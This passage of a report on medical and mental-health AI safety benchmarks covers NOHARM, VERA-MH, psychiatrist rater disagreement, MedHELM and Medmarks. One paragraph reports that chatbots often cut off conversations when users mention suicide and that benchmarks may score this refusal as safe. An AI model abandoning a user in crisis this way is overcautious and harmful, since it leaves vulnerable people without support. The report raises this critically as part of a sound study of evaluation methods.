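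According to the catalogue, developers released 57 new AI safety benchmarks in 2023, the most in any year and about four times as many as in 2022. The number fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. Solanke suggests the field may be moving from producing benchmarks to improving and managing existing ones.

Mental health doesn't fit this description, since at least ten of its tests date from 2025 or 2026, including four from August and September 2026. Both trends could be real, because the catalogue covers AI safety as a whole and interest may have moved from general tests to specialized ones. The decline may also be smaller than it looks, because new tests take time to be cited and catalogued, so counts for the most recent years tend to be too low. Solanke describes the 2026 figure as provisional.

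Even if fewer new tests appeared, the field would consolidate only if more groups used the same existing ones. Solanke puts only seven of the 195 in the "Popular" tier. The figures give little reason to expect the number of competing tests to shrink by itself.

### Medical safety scores and exam scores

Developers of medical AI already publish results on licensing exams and general reasoning tests. If these results predicted safety well, nobody would need separate safety benchmarks, and the incompatibility of the existing ones would matter less.

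In the first version of NOHARM, their test of medical advice, Wu and colleagues compared 31 models' results with those on five other tests. The Safety score had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.64 with LMArena, where users vote for the better of two replies. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in safety that each test accounts for, about 37% for GPQA-Diamond and 41% for LMArena.

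MedQA, the most directly medical of the five, uses questions from the US medical licensing exam. Its scores had no significant correlation with Safety, so a hospital can't use a high score as evidence that a model gives safe advice. The result doesn't prove that medical knowledge is irrelevant to safety, because MedQA is now saturated, and scores bunched near the top make a correlation hard to detect.

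NOHARM's own scores disagree with each other too. The first version reported three main ones:

- Safety measured how well a model avoided harm, with severe errors counting most.
- Completeness was the percentage of cases in which the model recommended every important action.
- Restraint was the percentage of recommended actions that were clearly appropriate rather than of uncertain value.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on Safety with 69.5%, and the clinical product LiSA 1.0 came first on Completeness with 67.1%. OpenAI's o3 mini came first on Restraint with 69.3% but last on Completeness with 28.2%.

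Caution and thoroughness conflicted across the 177 models and combinations of models tested, with a correlation of −0.69 between Restraint and Completeness. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint, because very cautious models left out necessary care and very permissive ones recommended too much. Two groups could therefore build careful benchmarks of "medical safety" and rank models in nearly opposite orders if one penalized doubtful advice and the other penalized missing advice.

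Wu and colleagues have since revised NOHARM substantially, so the correlations of 0.61 and 0.64 apply only to the earlier version. An AI judge now breaks each model's written answer into separate actions and matches them with the experts' ratings. The main score is a severity-weighted F1, which combines precision (how much of the model's advice was appropriate) with recall (how much of the appropriate advice it gave). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a model with 80% precision and 40% recall scores 53%, below the average of 60%. The researchers also added newer models and ten altered versions of each case. Any of these changes could change the correlation with other tests, even if the relation between medical safety and general ability had stayed the same.

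In the revised version, mild, moderate and severe harms are weighted 1:8:24. Slightly changing these weights or adding a penalty for long answers left the ranking almost unchanged. But the researchers deliberately chose weights for which the ranking was stable, so this doesn't show that weights are unimportant in general.

The instructions given to the models had a clearer effect. General-purpose models reached their best results only when the prompt asked for a complete answer, whereas specialized clinical products did not need that prompt. A comparison without it would therefore favour the clinical products.

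This room for choice is useful in marketing. *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026), written by Doximity's head of medical AI, presents NOHARM as a win for the company. AMBOSS, the maker of LiSA, also advertises first place in NOHARM. Both companies could be right if they refer to different scores, prompts or dates, but a hospital couldn't tell from the two announcements alone.

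Older research also found a moderate relation between exam scores and performance in clinical work. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies of clinical tasks and compared them with benchmark scores. MedQA predicted the clinical results best, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Medical question-and-answer benchmarks correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.79 on average. MedQA predicted performance in diagnosis and treatment fairly well, but it predicted communication with patients and overall management less well.

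GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a correlation of 0.54, nearly as strong as MedQA's. This suggests that, as in the economic tests, much of the relation comes from general ability rather than the exam's medical content.

The 0.59 is best treated as a rough estimate. Two-thirds of the "clinical" results came from multiple-choice questions, which resemble an exam more than a consultation, so the true relation with practice may be weaker. More than 40% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon had to estimate them from the others. Each task compared only 3.6 models on average. With three models, a rank correlation without ties can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so a single task provides very little evidence.

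### Splitting a disagreement into parts

These comparisons show that tests disagree, but they don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause. Research on corporate sustainability offers a way to find out. Agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) sorted the criteria of six agencies into one common list and divided the disagreement into three parts. These are which attributes a rating includes (scope), how the agency measures them (measurement) and how it combines them (weight) (Berg, 2022, *ESG Measurement and Impact*).

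The same arithmetic works for any two tests that report weighted averages. Let *w* be the weight of an item and *m* the system's mark on it. In its simplest form, the gap between test A and test B is the sum of three amounts:

- **Scope:** the total of *w* × *m* for items that only A includes, minus the same total for items that only B includes.
- **Measurement:** for each shared item, the average of the two weights × (*m* in A − *m* in B), added up.
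- **Weight:** for each shared item, the average of the two marks × (*w* in A − *w* in B), added up.

Suppose two tests assess how the same chatbot responds to suicidal users. Both check whether it recognizes the crisis and refers the user to help. Test A also checks for harmful content, and Test B also checks whether the chatbot calms the user.

| Item | Weight in A | Mark in A | Weight in B | Mark in B |
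|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the crisis | 0.4 | 90 | 0.3 | 70 |
| Refers the user to help | 0.4 | 80 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Avoids harmful content | 0.2 | 100 | – | – |
| Calms the user | – | – | 0.2 | 30 |
| **Total score** | | **88** | | **57** |

Scope accounts for 14 of the 31 points in the gap, because the chatbot earns 20 points for avoiding harmful content in A and only 6 for calming the user in B. Measurement accounts for another 16, because the chatbot's marks for recognition and referral are each 20 points higher in A (0.35 × 20 + 0.45 × 20). Weight adds just one point, because A gives more weight to recognition and B to referral, and the two effects nearly cancel (80 × 0.1 − 70 × 0.1). The gap would shrink to about 15 points if the two groups agreed on how to mark recognition and referral, but would still be 30 if they agreed only on the weights of those two items.

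For the ESG ratings, Berg and colleagues attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weight. They also found that an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the marks it gave that company in individual categories. An AI judge might similarly give a warm and fluent reply high marks for safety as well as empathy.

Nobody seems to have applied this method to AI safety benchmarks yet. It should be easier in one respect, because many benchmark builders publish their weights, whereas Berg and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the agencies' weights. But the ESG percentages can't be carried over directly, because the formula assumes a weighted average. It doesn't work for a test in which a chatbot must meet every criterion, or one in which a single missed referral means a score of zero. Under rules like these, the way a test combines its items could easily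 account for more than 6% of the disagreement.

"Measurement" would also cover more causes of disagreement in AI tests than in ESG ratings. Two agencies assess the same company, but two benchmarks usually give the same chatbot different situations and so assess different replies. To separate these causes, researchers could collect one model's replies to the situations in both tests, then score all of them with both rubrics and both judges. Sprigler and colleagues have done part of this by giving the same replies to different judges. Suites that run many tests under shared procedures could do much of the rest.

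The results would help decide what kind of consolidation is worthwhile. If measurement caused most of the disagreement, shared definitions and judges would help most. If scope did, the tests might be measuring different things, and each group would only need to state clearly what its test covers. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardizing ESG ratings themselves because they fear this would lock in an imperfect measure.

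In a later summary of the ESG research, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings will continue to disagree because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single outcome to check them against. A credit rating can be checked against whether the borrower repays. Medical AI has some outcomes of this kind, since hospitals can count wrong prescriptions and missed diagnoses. A chatbot company rarely learns what happened to a suicidal user after the conversation ended, so most mental health benchmarks rely on clinicians' opinions of what a good reply would have been.

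## Disagreement among the experts who set the answers

Sprigler and colleagues blamed differing metric definitions for most of the disagreement between counselling benchmarks. But shared definitions help only if the experts who apply them give similar marks. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate the same chatbot replies with the same rubric, and they agreed very little. Clinicians who used VERA-MH, Spring Health's suicide-risk test, agreed far more often.

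### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The Stanford-led team wrote prompts from imaginary users with problems such as depression, psychosis and ADHD, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. The psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Each point on each scale had a written description. Beforehand, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through the scales, practising on other replies and discussing their differences.

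The table gives the ICC for each factor and each psychiatrist's average mark. On the two harm factors, 5 means no harm.

| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
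| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Researchers usually call an ICC below 0.40 poor, and all eight are below 0.30. Averaging the three psychiatrists' marks improves reliability, but the best factor still reaches only 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their marks for replies about suicidal thoughts lay 0.60 points from the average, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. That difference is small on a five-point scale, and the psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. Still, seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm.

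Later interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of what a chatbot should do. Rater A put safety first and asked whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and worried about replies so cold that the person "closes the chat and doesn't try again". Rater C stressed cultural context, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another.

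The three differed most over boundaries. Rater C gave a high mark only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so C gave 332 of the 360 a mark of 2. Rater A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to be providing therapy. Where A gave a 4 and C a 2, the average is 3, the rubric's mark for a partial disclaimer, although neither psychiatrist thought that described the reply.

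Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements come from legitimate clinical philosophies and that more training wouldn't remove them. That is plausible, but the rubric probably contributed. On boundaries, it describes a 2 as a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 must clearly state the chatbot's role and, where warranted, recommend professional care. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Two separate yes-or-no questions might have led A and C to agree on what the reply contained, though they could still have disagreed about how much the missing disclaimer matters.

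By the printed rubric, Rater C's high marks on the harm factors mean that C saw less danger than the other two raters, although the paper treats them as a sign that C saw more. That makes C the most lenient of the three on harm, but the strictest on boundaries and empathy. A benchmark based on C's opinions could therefore pass or fail the same chatbot depending on which factors its builders called "safety".

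The study has other limits. Three psychiatrists can't represent a profession, and the team chose them partly for their different specialties and approaches. Each outlook comes from one person, so nobody can tell how much of it is clinical philosophy and how much is personal habit. All three trained in the United States. They judged single replies and had to imagine who was asking and what would happen next. Jafari and colleagues call the result an "existence proof", meaning that expert disagreement can be this large, not that it always is.

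A later poll makes it less likely that the three raters were unusual. According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a talk about the findings, and opinions on safety, empathy and correctness split almost evenly. But an audience poll is much weaker evidence than 8,640 marks from trained raters. Psychiatrists also disagree about human patients. In field trials of their current diagnostic manual, agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

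### How VERA-MH works

Belli and colleagues divided VERA-MH's 100 simulated users by suicide risk, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and a control group of 10 at no risk. They randomly assigned other characteristics, such as age, isolation and willingness to talk about suicide. Early simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team made them more realistic, partly by telling them to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful, and many now quit in apparent frustration.

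Instead of giving an overall opinion of the conversation, the judge answers a series of mostly yes-or-no questions. These are examples of what lowers the rating in each of the five dimensions:

| Dimension | High potential for harm | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|
| Detects Potential Risk | Misses signs of suicide risk | Sees risk where there is none |
| Confirms Risk | Never clarifies whether the user is suicidal or safe | Keeps asking about safety without a new reason |
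| Guides to Human Care | Gives no crisis contact when the user needs one | Gives an overwhelming list of resources |
| Supportive Conversation | Blames or shames the user | Sounds robotic or repetitive |
| Follows AI Boundaries | Describes suicide methods or diagnoses the user | Doesn't remind the user that it is an AI |

Suppose a user hints at suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot responds kindly and gives a crisis number but never asks whether the user is safe. The judge finds no fault under Detects Potential Risk, so that dimension gets "best practice". Under Confirms Risk, the judge answers yes when asked whether the chatbot failed to clarify the danger, so that dimension gets "high potential for harm", and the judge moves on to Guides to Human Care. The developer learns which question caused the bad rating, but not whether the chatbot would have failed later questions in the same dimension.

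Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each of the 100 users. Two judges rate each conversation on five dimensions, which makes 2,000 ratings, at a cost of about $220 per chatbot in May 2026. For each dimension, they first report the share of all conversations in which it was not relevant, usually because there was no suicide risk. They then report the share of the remaining conversations that received each of the other three ratings. If a dimension is irrelevant in 20 of 200 conversations and the chatbot follows best practice in 90 of the other 180, the results are 10% "not relevant" and 50% "best practice".

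### The validation study and who ran it

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared the AI judge with human clinicians on an earlier version of the test. The researchers paired ten simulated users with three chatbots and had three models play each user, which produced 90 conversations. Six clinicians took part (two psychologists and four counsellors or therapists), and three of them rated each conversation independently.

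The clinicians' agreement was 0.77, above the minimum of 0.70 that the researchers had set. All three clinicians gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. The AI judges matched the clinicians' majority verdict about as closely (0.77 to 0.82, depending on the model), but they were worse at finding the most serious failures, missing 15% to 23% of the ratings where most clinicians chose "high potential for harm".

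In 63 of the 229 cases where two clinicians disagreed, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". This was the most common kind of disagreement. The rubric helps explain it, because a different answer to one serious question can move a rating from best to worst.

Clinicians found the simulated users' overall presentation mostly realistic but their writing style less so. The researchers had told each simulated user how openly to discuss suicide, but the clinicians' impressions matched that instruction only 36.5% of the time. The test may therefore include fewer users who reveal little than the researchers intended, and those users are often the hardest to help.

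Spring Health ran and paid for the study. It employed the six clinicians and all the authors, who also held equity in the company. The researchers acknowledge that the clinicians may have agreed partly because they shared an employer's training and risk policies. The clinicians also received training beforehand and general feedback after each set of 30 conversations. The current version has ten times as many simulated users and a revised rubric, so the 0.77 may not apply to it.

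The company also uses the test on its own product. In *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI*, Mathew, the chief product officer, reports that Spring Health's chatbot first scored 76 out of 100, then 82 after the company improved how the chatbot handles the wait for a human clinician. Mathew also says that it beat general-purpose chatbots. The improvement may well be real, since the first result pointed to a specific weakness, but the company had an obvious advantage over competitors because it wrote the rubric. The single score also requires a rule for combining the dimensions, whereas Belli and colleagues publish the results as a grid.

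Outsiders have some influence over the test. Spring Health released it in October 2025 with the support of an expert council, and gave clinicians, researchers and AI developers 60 days to comment (Spring Health, 2025). One council member, the psychiatrist Nina Vasan, is also a co-author of the three-psychiatrist study. On 25 September 2026 Spring Health opened another rubric, on harm from others, for public comment (Spring Health, 2026). The code is also public, so critics can change the rubric and run their own version.

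Spring Health wants VERA-MH to become a standard. In *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026), the company asks employers, benefits consultants and policymakers to require the test. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry consortium, already lists it. A validation study by clinicians from other organizations would make a much better case for requiring it.

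### Whether the two results conflict

Across all eight factors, the three psychiatrists reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, compared with 0.77 for VERA-MH's clinicians. Both studies calculated the same statistic, so a difference in statistics doesn't explain the gap.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the replies being rated. Agreement statistics are lower when replies are similar in quality, even if the raters are equally careful. For example, suppose the true quality of a set of replies has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and the raters' errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. The ICC is then 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or 0.2. If the same raters marked replies whose quality had a standard deviation of 1 point, it would be 1² / (1² + 0.6²), or about 0.74. In the three-psychiatrist study, the average marks for harm were all between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so most replies probably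 seemed fairly safe. VERA-MH's conversations received a wider range of ratings, with 31% at "best practice" and 24% at "high potential for harm".

The more important difference is what the clinicians had to judge. Of the 322 "high potential for harm" ratings that VERA-MH's clinicians gave, 144 were for failing to establish whether the user was suicidal or safe. Another 134 were for failing to guide the user to human care, such as by not giving a round-the-clock crisis contact. A reader can check most of these failures in the transcript. Supportive Conversation, the dimension closest to empathy, accounted for only two ratings.

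VERA-MH also settles in advance a question that divided the psychiatrists, because its rubric treats a missing reminder that the chatbot is an AI as suboptimal but not harmful. Raters A and C could both apply that rule and give the same rating, even if C still thought the rule too lenient. Belli and colleagues found that breaking the rubric into separate questions made clinicians more consistent.

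The two results are compatible, because clinicians can agree on whether a chatbot took certain steps and still disagree about whether its reply was good. Leaving contested judgments out of a rubric can raise agreement. If the only question were whether the chatbot gave a crisis number, clinicians would agree almost perfectly, but a chatbot that added the number to every message and ignored everything the user said would pass.

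VERA-MH is much better than that, and its narrow scope is reasonable for a minimum safety check. It draws on suicide-prevention guidelines, and few clinicians would defend a chatbot that ignores a suicidal user. To find out how much the rubric leaves out, researchers could ask the three psychiatrists to rate the same conversations both with the rubric and by their overall opinion.

### Reporting each outlook and the spread of opinion

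Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting the results for each clinical outlook separately. On boundaries, the four models would then get 3.8 from the safety-first psychiatrist, 3.5 from the one focused on engagement and 2.1 from the one focused on culture, instead of a single average of 3.2. A clinic that wants explicit disclaimers could look at the lowest figure. A service for people with no other source of help might worry more about replies that drive users away.

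Reporting separate results for each of three outlooks would turn VERA-MH's 20 numbers into 60, making systems harder to compare. Researchers would also need many more clinicians to find out whether these outlooks are common and whether there are others. Otherwise, a benchmark might turn one psychiatrist's preferences into an official category.

A simpler option is to publish the spread of ratings along with the average. Ratings of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as ratings of 1, 3 and 5, but only the second set suggests that one expert saw a serious problem. Stanford HAI suggests having a person look more closely when experts disagree like this. That could work well during development, when a team has time to review disputed replies, but it is less useful to a buyer who has to accept or reject a product.

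Transluce's split between well-understood and exploratory behaviours suggests a compromise, in which a common test would set pass marks only for behaviours on which clinicians broadly agree and report the other results without one. This seems the most workable of these options because experts wouldn't have to settle every dispute first. Someone would still have to decide which behaviours count as settled, and clinicians may be wrong even where they agree.

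### Outcomes in real users

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (JMIR Mental Health), Morrin (2026) argues that transcripts alone can't show whether a conversation did harm. Two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind. Some of the patients at highest risk say the least, while some patients with severely disorganized thoughts may pose no danger to anyone. A chatbot can also contribute to harm without writing anything obviously unsafe, for example if someone loses sleep to long conversations or withdraws from other people.

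Researchers could ask people, after a conversation with a chatbot, how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it and how strongly they want to continue the conversation. They could also track people's sleep and behaviour afterwards. To study more serious outcomes, Morrin proposes that patients donate their transcripts and allow researchers to link them to health records, which would show hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. Researchers could also compare chatbot settings in supervised experiments.

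Many chatbots abruptly break off the conversation when a user mentions suicide, and a benchmark may score this refusal as safe. But in psychotherapy, ending treatment early is associated with poorer outcomes, and a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. Morrin doesn't claim this proves that chatbot refusals are harmful. An experiment could measure what users do after a refusal, instead of relying on the opinions of another panel of clinicians, and the results could change how a benchmark scores refusals.

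Outcome studies also have problems. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so researchers following 10,000 ordinary users would expect one or two deaths a year, far too few to compare chatbots. They would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as distress or contact with a crisis service, and show that these predict serious harm. Heavy users may have been unwell before they started, which makes it hard to identify the chatbot's effect from health records alone. Companies also replace models so quickly that a model may be gone before a long study of it ends. Linking intimate conversations to medical records would need strict consent and privacy rules.

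Morrin also wants evaluations to follow a conversation turn by turn, to show when risk first appears and how it builds. That makes clinical sense, but clinicians in Rein and colleagues' study agreed barely more than they would by chance when they labelled conversations this way. More detailed transcripts won't help much if experts can't agree on how to interpret them.

Outcomes are probably most useful for checking a benchmark's rules, since measuring them for every new model would take too long. Researchers could compare chatbots that ask directly about suicidal thoughts with otherwise identical ones that don't, and measure how many at-risk users contact a person who can help. The failure to ask accounted for 45% of the harm ratings in VERA-MH's validation study. If asking made no difference, or put users off, clinicians' close agreement on that question would be a poor reason to keep the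 rule.

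## Merging existing benchmarks into suites, with medicine as the main case

Clinicians may never agree on one rubric, and outcome studies take years. In the meantime, researchers can keep existing tests and run them together as a suite. If every model gets the same prompts and the same judges, differences in their scores can't be due to differences in procedure. Medicine has gone furthest with this approach, above all with MedHELM, a Stanford-led suite of 37 benchmarks.

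### From exam questions to suites

Early medical benchmarks mostly consisted of exam questions. These are easy to score because each has one right answer, but models soon mastered them. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84–90% on questions like those in the US licensing exam, but only 45–69% on tests of practice and 40–50% on safety assessments. The size of this gap doesn't mean much, because an exam score is the share of questions answered correctly, while many practice tests award points for parts of an answer.

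HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, made it practical to score free-text answers on a large scale. Physicians from 26 specialties, 262 in all, wrote scoring criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and an AI judge checks each reply against those criteria.

HealthBench soon attracted criticism for what it left out. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, argue that its criteria reward exhaustive, cautious replies. That suits a chatbot advising patients on its own, but an assistant used by a doctor can give a short answer and wait for the next question. HealthBench also omits much of clinicians' daily work, such as writing notes and reviewing orders. Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues (2025), in *Mindbench.ai*, object that only a few of its cases concern mental health and that most of the clinicians who scored them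 worked in other fields. This understates the number of mental health cases, since *HealthBench-Psych* later found 610 such conversations, about 12% of the total.

### How MedHELM works

Bedi and colleagues started with tasks that medical staff do, which they took from an earlier review. With a clinician's help, they sorted the tasks into five categories: clinical decisions, clinical notes, communication with patients, research and administration. They then asked 29 clinicians from 14 specialties to match each subcategory to a category. The clinicians chose the intended category 96.7% of the time and made 107 comments. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

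Next, the team looked for a test for every subcategory. They found 19 existing benchmarks and made five more from medical datasets that nobody had yet used to test language models. The other 13 are new, and 12 of them use patient records. Many of the new ones cover administration, such as deciding whether a patient qualifies for hospice care. Every subcategory now has at least one benchmark, but 15 of the 22 have only one, so a single badly designed test can distort the result for a whole subcategory.

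Each benchmark uses a single prompt, worded identically for every model. This makes the comparison repeatable but not necessarily fair to every system, because in NOHARM general-purpose models performed best only when the prompt asked for a complete answer.

When a question has a single right answer, software checks for an exact match. For 13 benchmarks with free-text answers, a jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) rates each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and clarity. The score is the average of the nine marks. Clarity hardly affects the ranking, because the jurors' average marks for it were all between 4.7 and 5. None of the three criteria directly measures harm, so an answer could lose as many points for leaving out a trivial detail as for leaving out a vital warning.

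All three juror models were also among the models being compared, so they graded their own answers. Bedi and colleagues tried other combinations of jurors and got the same best and worst models on 12 of the 13 benchmarks. Serious favouritism therefore seems unlikely, although the middle rankings could still have changed.

### How closely the jury matches clinicians

Twenty clinicians scored 56 of the answers on the same three criteria. The ICC between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury can stand in for clinicians, whose time is scarce and expensive.

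The evidence for this is thin. In their earlier preprint, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) reported a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69 for the jury's figure. They also gave separate results for the two benchmarks from which the answers came:

| Agreement with clinicians (ICC) | Clinical notes (31 answers) | Patients' questions (25 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Jury of three models | 0.31 | 0.63 |
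| ROUGE-L, which counts shared wording | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore, which compares meaning | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| One clinician with another | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On each benchmark, one of the simpler automatic measures agreed more closely with the clinicians than the jury did. There were so few answers that these differences could be due to chance, but so could the jury's narrow overall lead.

The comparison also slightly favours the jury, because its 0.47 measures agreement with the average of several clinicians' marks, which is less erratic than the individual marks behind the 0.43. Before calculating either figure, the team rescaled each rater's marks to remove differences in strictness. A jury that gave every answer one point too many would therefore get the same ICC, which matters when setting a pass mark.

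### Ranking by win rate

A suite needs some way to combine exact matches, jury marks and other scores. MedHELM's main ranking uses the win rate, which is the share of a model's comparisons with other models that it wins. Each model is compared with every other model on each benchmark, and wins if its score is at least as high.

DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini came first with a win rate of 66%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro came last with 23%. The models' average scores were much closer together, between 0.68 and 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a win rate counts a one-point win the same as a 40-point win. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now old.

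A model's win rate also depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the suite. Here are some invented scores:

| Benchmark | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 80 | 78 | 60 | 55 |
| Diagnosis | 75 | 73 | 60 | 55 |
| Avoiding harm | 50 | 90 | 70 | 65 |
| Billing codes | 70 | 66 | 68 | 67 |

Suppose the suite starts with models A and B and the first three benchmarks, then adds the other two models, and finally the billing test.

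| What the suite contains | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, three benchmarks | 67% (2 of 3) | 33% (1 of 3) |
| All four models, three benchmarks | 67% (6 of 9) | 78% (7 of 9) |
| All four models, four benchmarks | 75% (9 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |

Adding C and D puts B ahead of A, although A's and B's scores have not changed. C and D both beat A on avoiding harm, while B beats them on every test so far. Adding the billing test then puts A back in front, because B comes last on it by one point. B still has the higher average, 77 to 69, and is far safer.

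MedHELM itself shows smaller movements of this kind. The preprint ranked nine models on 35 benchmarks, and the journal version ranked the same nine after adding two more benchmarks on clinical decisions. o3-mini rose from 64% to 66% and tied with DeepSeek R1, while GPT-4o mini fell from 39% to 37%. The new benchmarks may not explain all of these changes, because the team may have changed other things too.

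The category scores are more useful to a buyer. DeepSeek R1 did best at communicating with patients (0.89) and o3-mini at clinical decisions (0.77), while two Claude models led in administration with just 0.63. A hospital that wants help with discharge instructions can look at the relevant scores and ignore the overall winner. Without a suite, it would have to gather these scores from separate papers that tested different models.

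### Private data and the Medmarks alternative

Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) complain in *Medmarks* that other researchers cannot reproduce MedHELM because it relies largely on restricted datasets. Of MedHELM's 37 benchmarks, 16 are public, seven require approval and 14 are private, so "largely" is fair if the seven count as restricted. Outsiders can rerun up to 23 benchmarks, but Bedi and colleagues acknowledge that this only partly confirms the ranking.

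The team had good reasons to keep data private. Many of the records belong to real patients, and models can't learn the answers to unpublished questions. Other researchers can submit a model, which the team tests on its own secure computers before publishing the scores. But outsiders can't read the private questions, so they can't check the scoring key for wrong answers.

Medmarks contains 30 benchmarks, all open to anyone. Warner and colleagues used it to test 61 models, some with several settings, and ranked them separately on questions with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. An overall ranking would have hidden that Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable questions but eighth of 12 on the open-ended tasks, where GPT-5.2 led.

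When benchmark questions are public, developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. Eight of the benchmarks also come with separate training questions, which Warner and colleagues offer as material for improving models. A model trained on these may get better at that type of question without becoming more useful in a clinic. A suite could combine the advantages of open and private benchmarks by publishing most of its questions and withholding others of the same kind. A model that did much better on the public questions would probably have been trained on them.

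### Gaps in the tests that suites collect

A suite can only be as good as the benchmarks in it. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, audited 56 medical benchmarks with MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria that runs from a benchmark's design to its maintenance. These are some of the most common faults:

| Fault | Benchmarks (of 56) |
|---|---|
| No test of whether the model can express uncertainty | 51 |
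| No test of whether small changes to the input upset the model | 50 |
| No protection against models having seen the questions in training | 49 |
| No clear plan for maintenance | 45 |
| No check of the model's reasoning | 27 |
| No attention to safety and fairness in the design | 25 |

Chen and colleagues describe the first two faults and the lack of attention to reasoning as a "systematic neglect" of safety. A model that guesses a dose with complete confidence is dangerous, and so is one whose advice changes with the wording of a question. But this is safety in a particular sense, since a benchmark could have all three faults and still measure harmful advice very well. By the simpler standard in the last row of the table, 31 of the 56 addressed safety and fairness at least to some extent.

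An AI model proposed the audit's marks and three language-technology researchers corrected them, so some of the model's mistakes may remain. The researchers also relied on public documents, so a benchmark with an unpublished maintenance plan would count as having none.

MedHELM has some of the same gaps. Bedi and colleagues name four safety benchmarks, and three of them test whether a model can spot a problem in somebody else's text. In RaceBias, for instance, the model reads a medical question and an answer and decides whether the answer is racially biased or otherwise harmful. A model could do this well and still give biased answers itself. The fourth benchmark tests medical calculations. Bedi and colleagues leave systematic testing for harmful recommendations to future work, and they don't measure whether a model is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that came last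 on all four safety benchmarks and first on the other 33 would still have a win rate of 89%, so a high rank in MedHELM is weak evidence of safety.

Suites can also inherit wrong answers from the benchmarks they include. In one radiology benchmark, some reference summaries contained facts from the patient's record that the models were not given. Bedi and colleagues removed the doubtful cases, and the ranking stayed the same. Warner and colleagues noticed that some newer judge models have enough medical knowledge to overrule a poor reference answer. This may make the score more accurate, but it also makes the score depend on the judge's medical knowledge.

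But a suite can correct a fault in many benchmarks at once. Warner and colleagues ran nearly all their multiple-choice tests three times and shuffled the answer options in two of the runs. On M-ARC, a set of 100 difficult questions, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart with shuffling, but two points apart when the order stayed the same. In the audit, 50 of the 56 benchmarks lacked this kind of robustness check, and the suite's builders could add it without rewriting any questions.

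### MindBench.ai and ImpactBench

Two platforms try to do something similar for the psychological effects of chatbots. MindBench.ai is a partnership between researchers and the National Alliance on Mental Illness (NAMI), a large US organization for people with mental illness and their families. Dwyer and colleagues built it on their experience with a database of mental health apps, keeping 48 of the database's 105 questions and adding 59 for language models. MindBench.ai gives facts about each chatbot that users would struggle to find themselves, such as how long the company keeps their conversations, and tests the underlying models.

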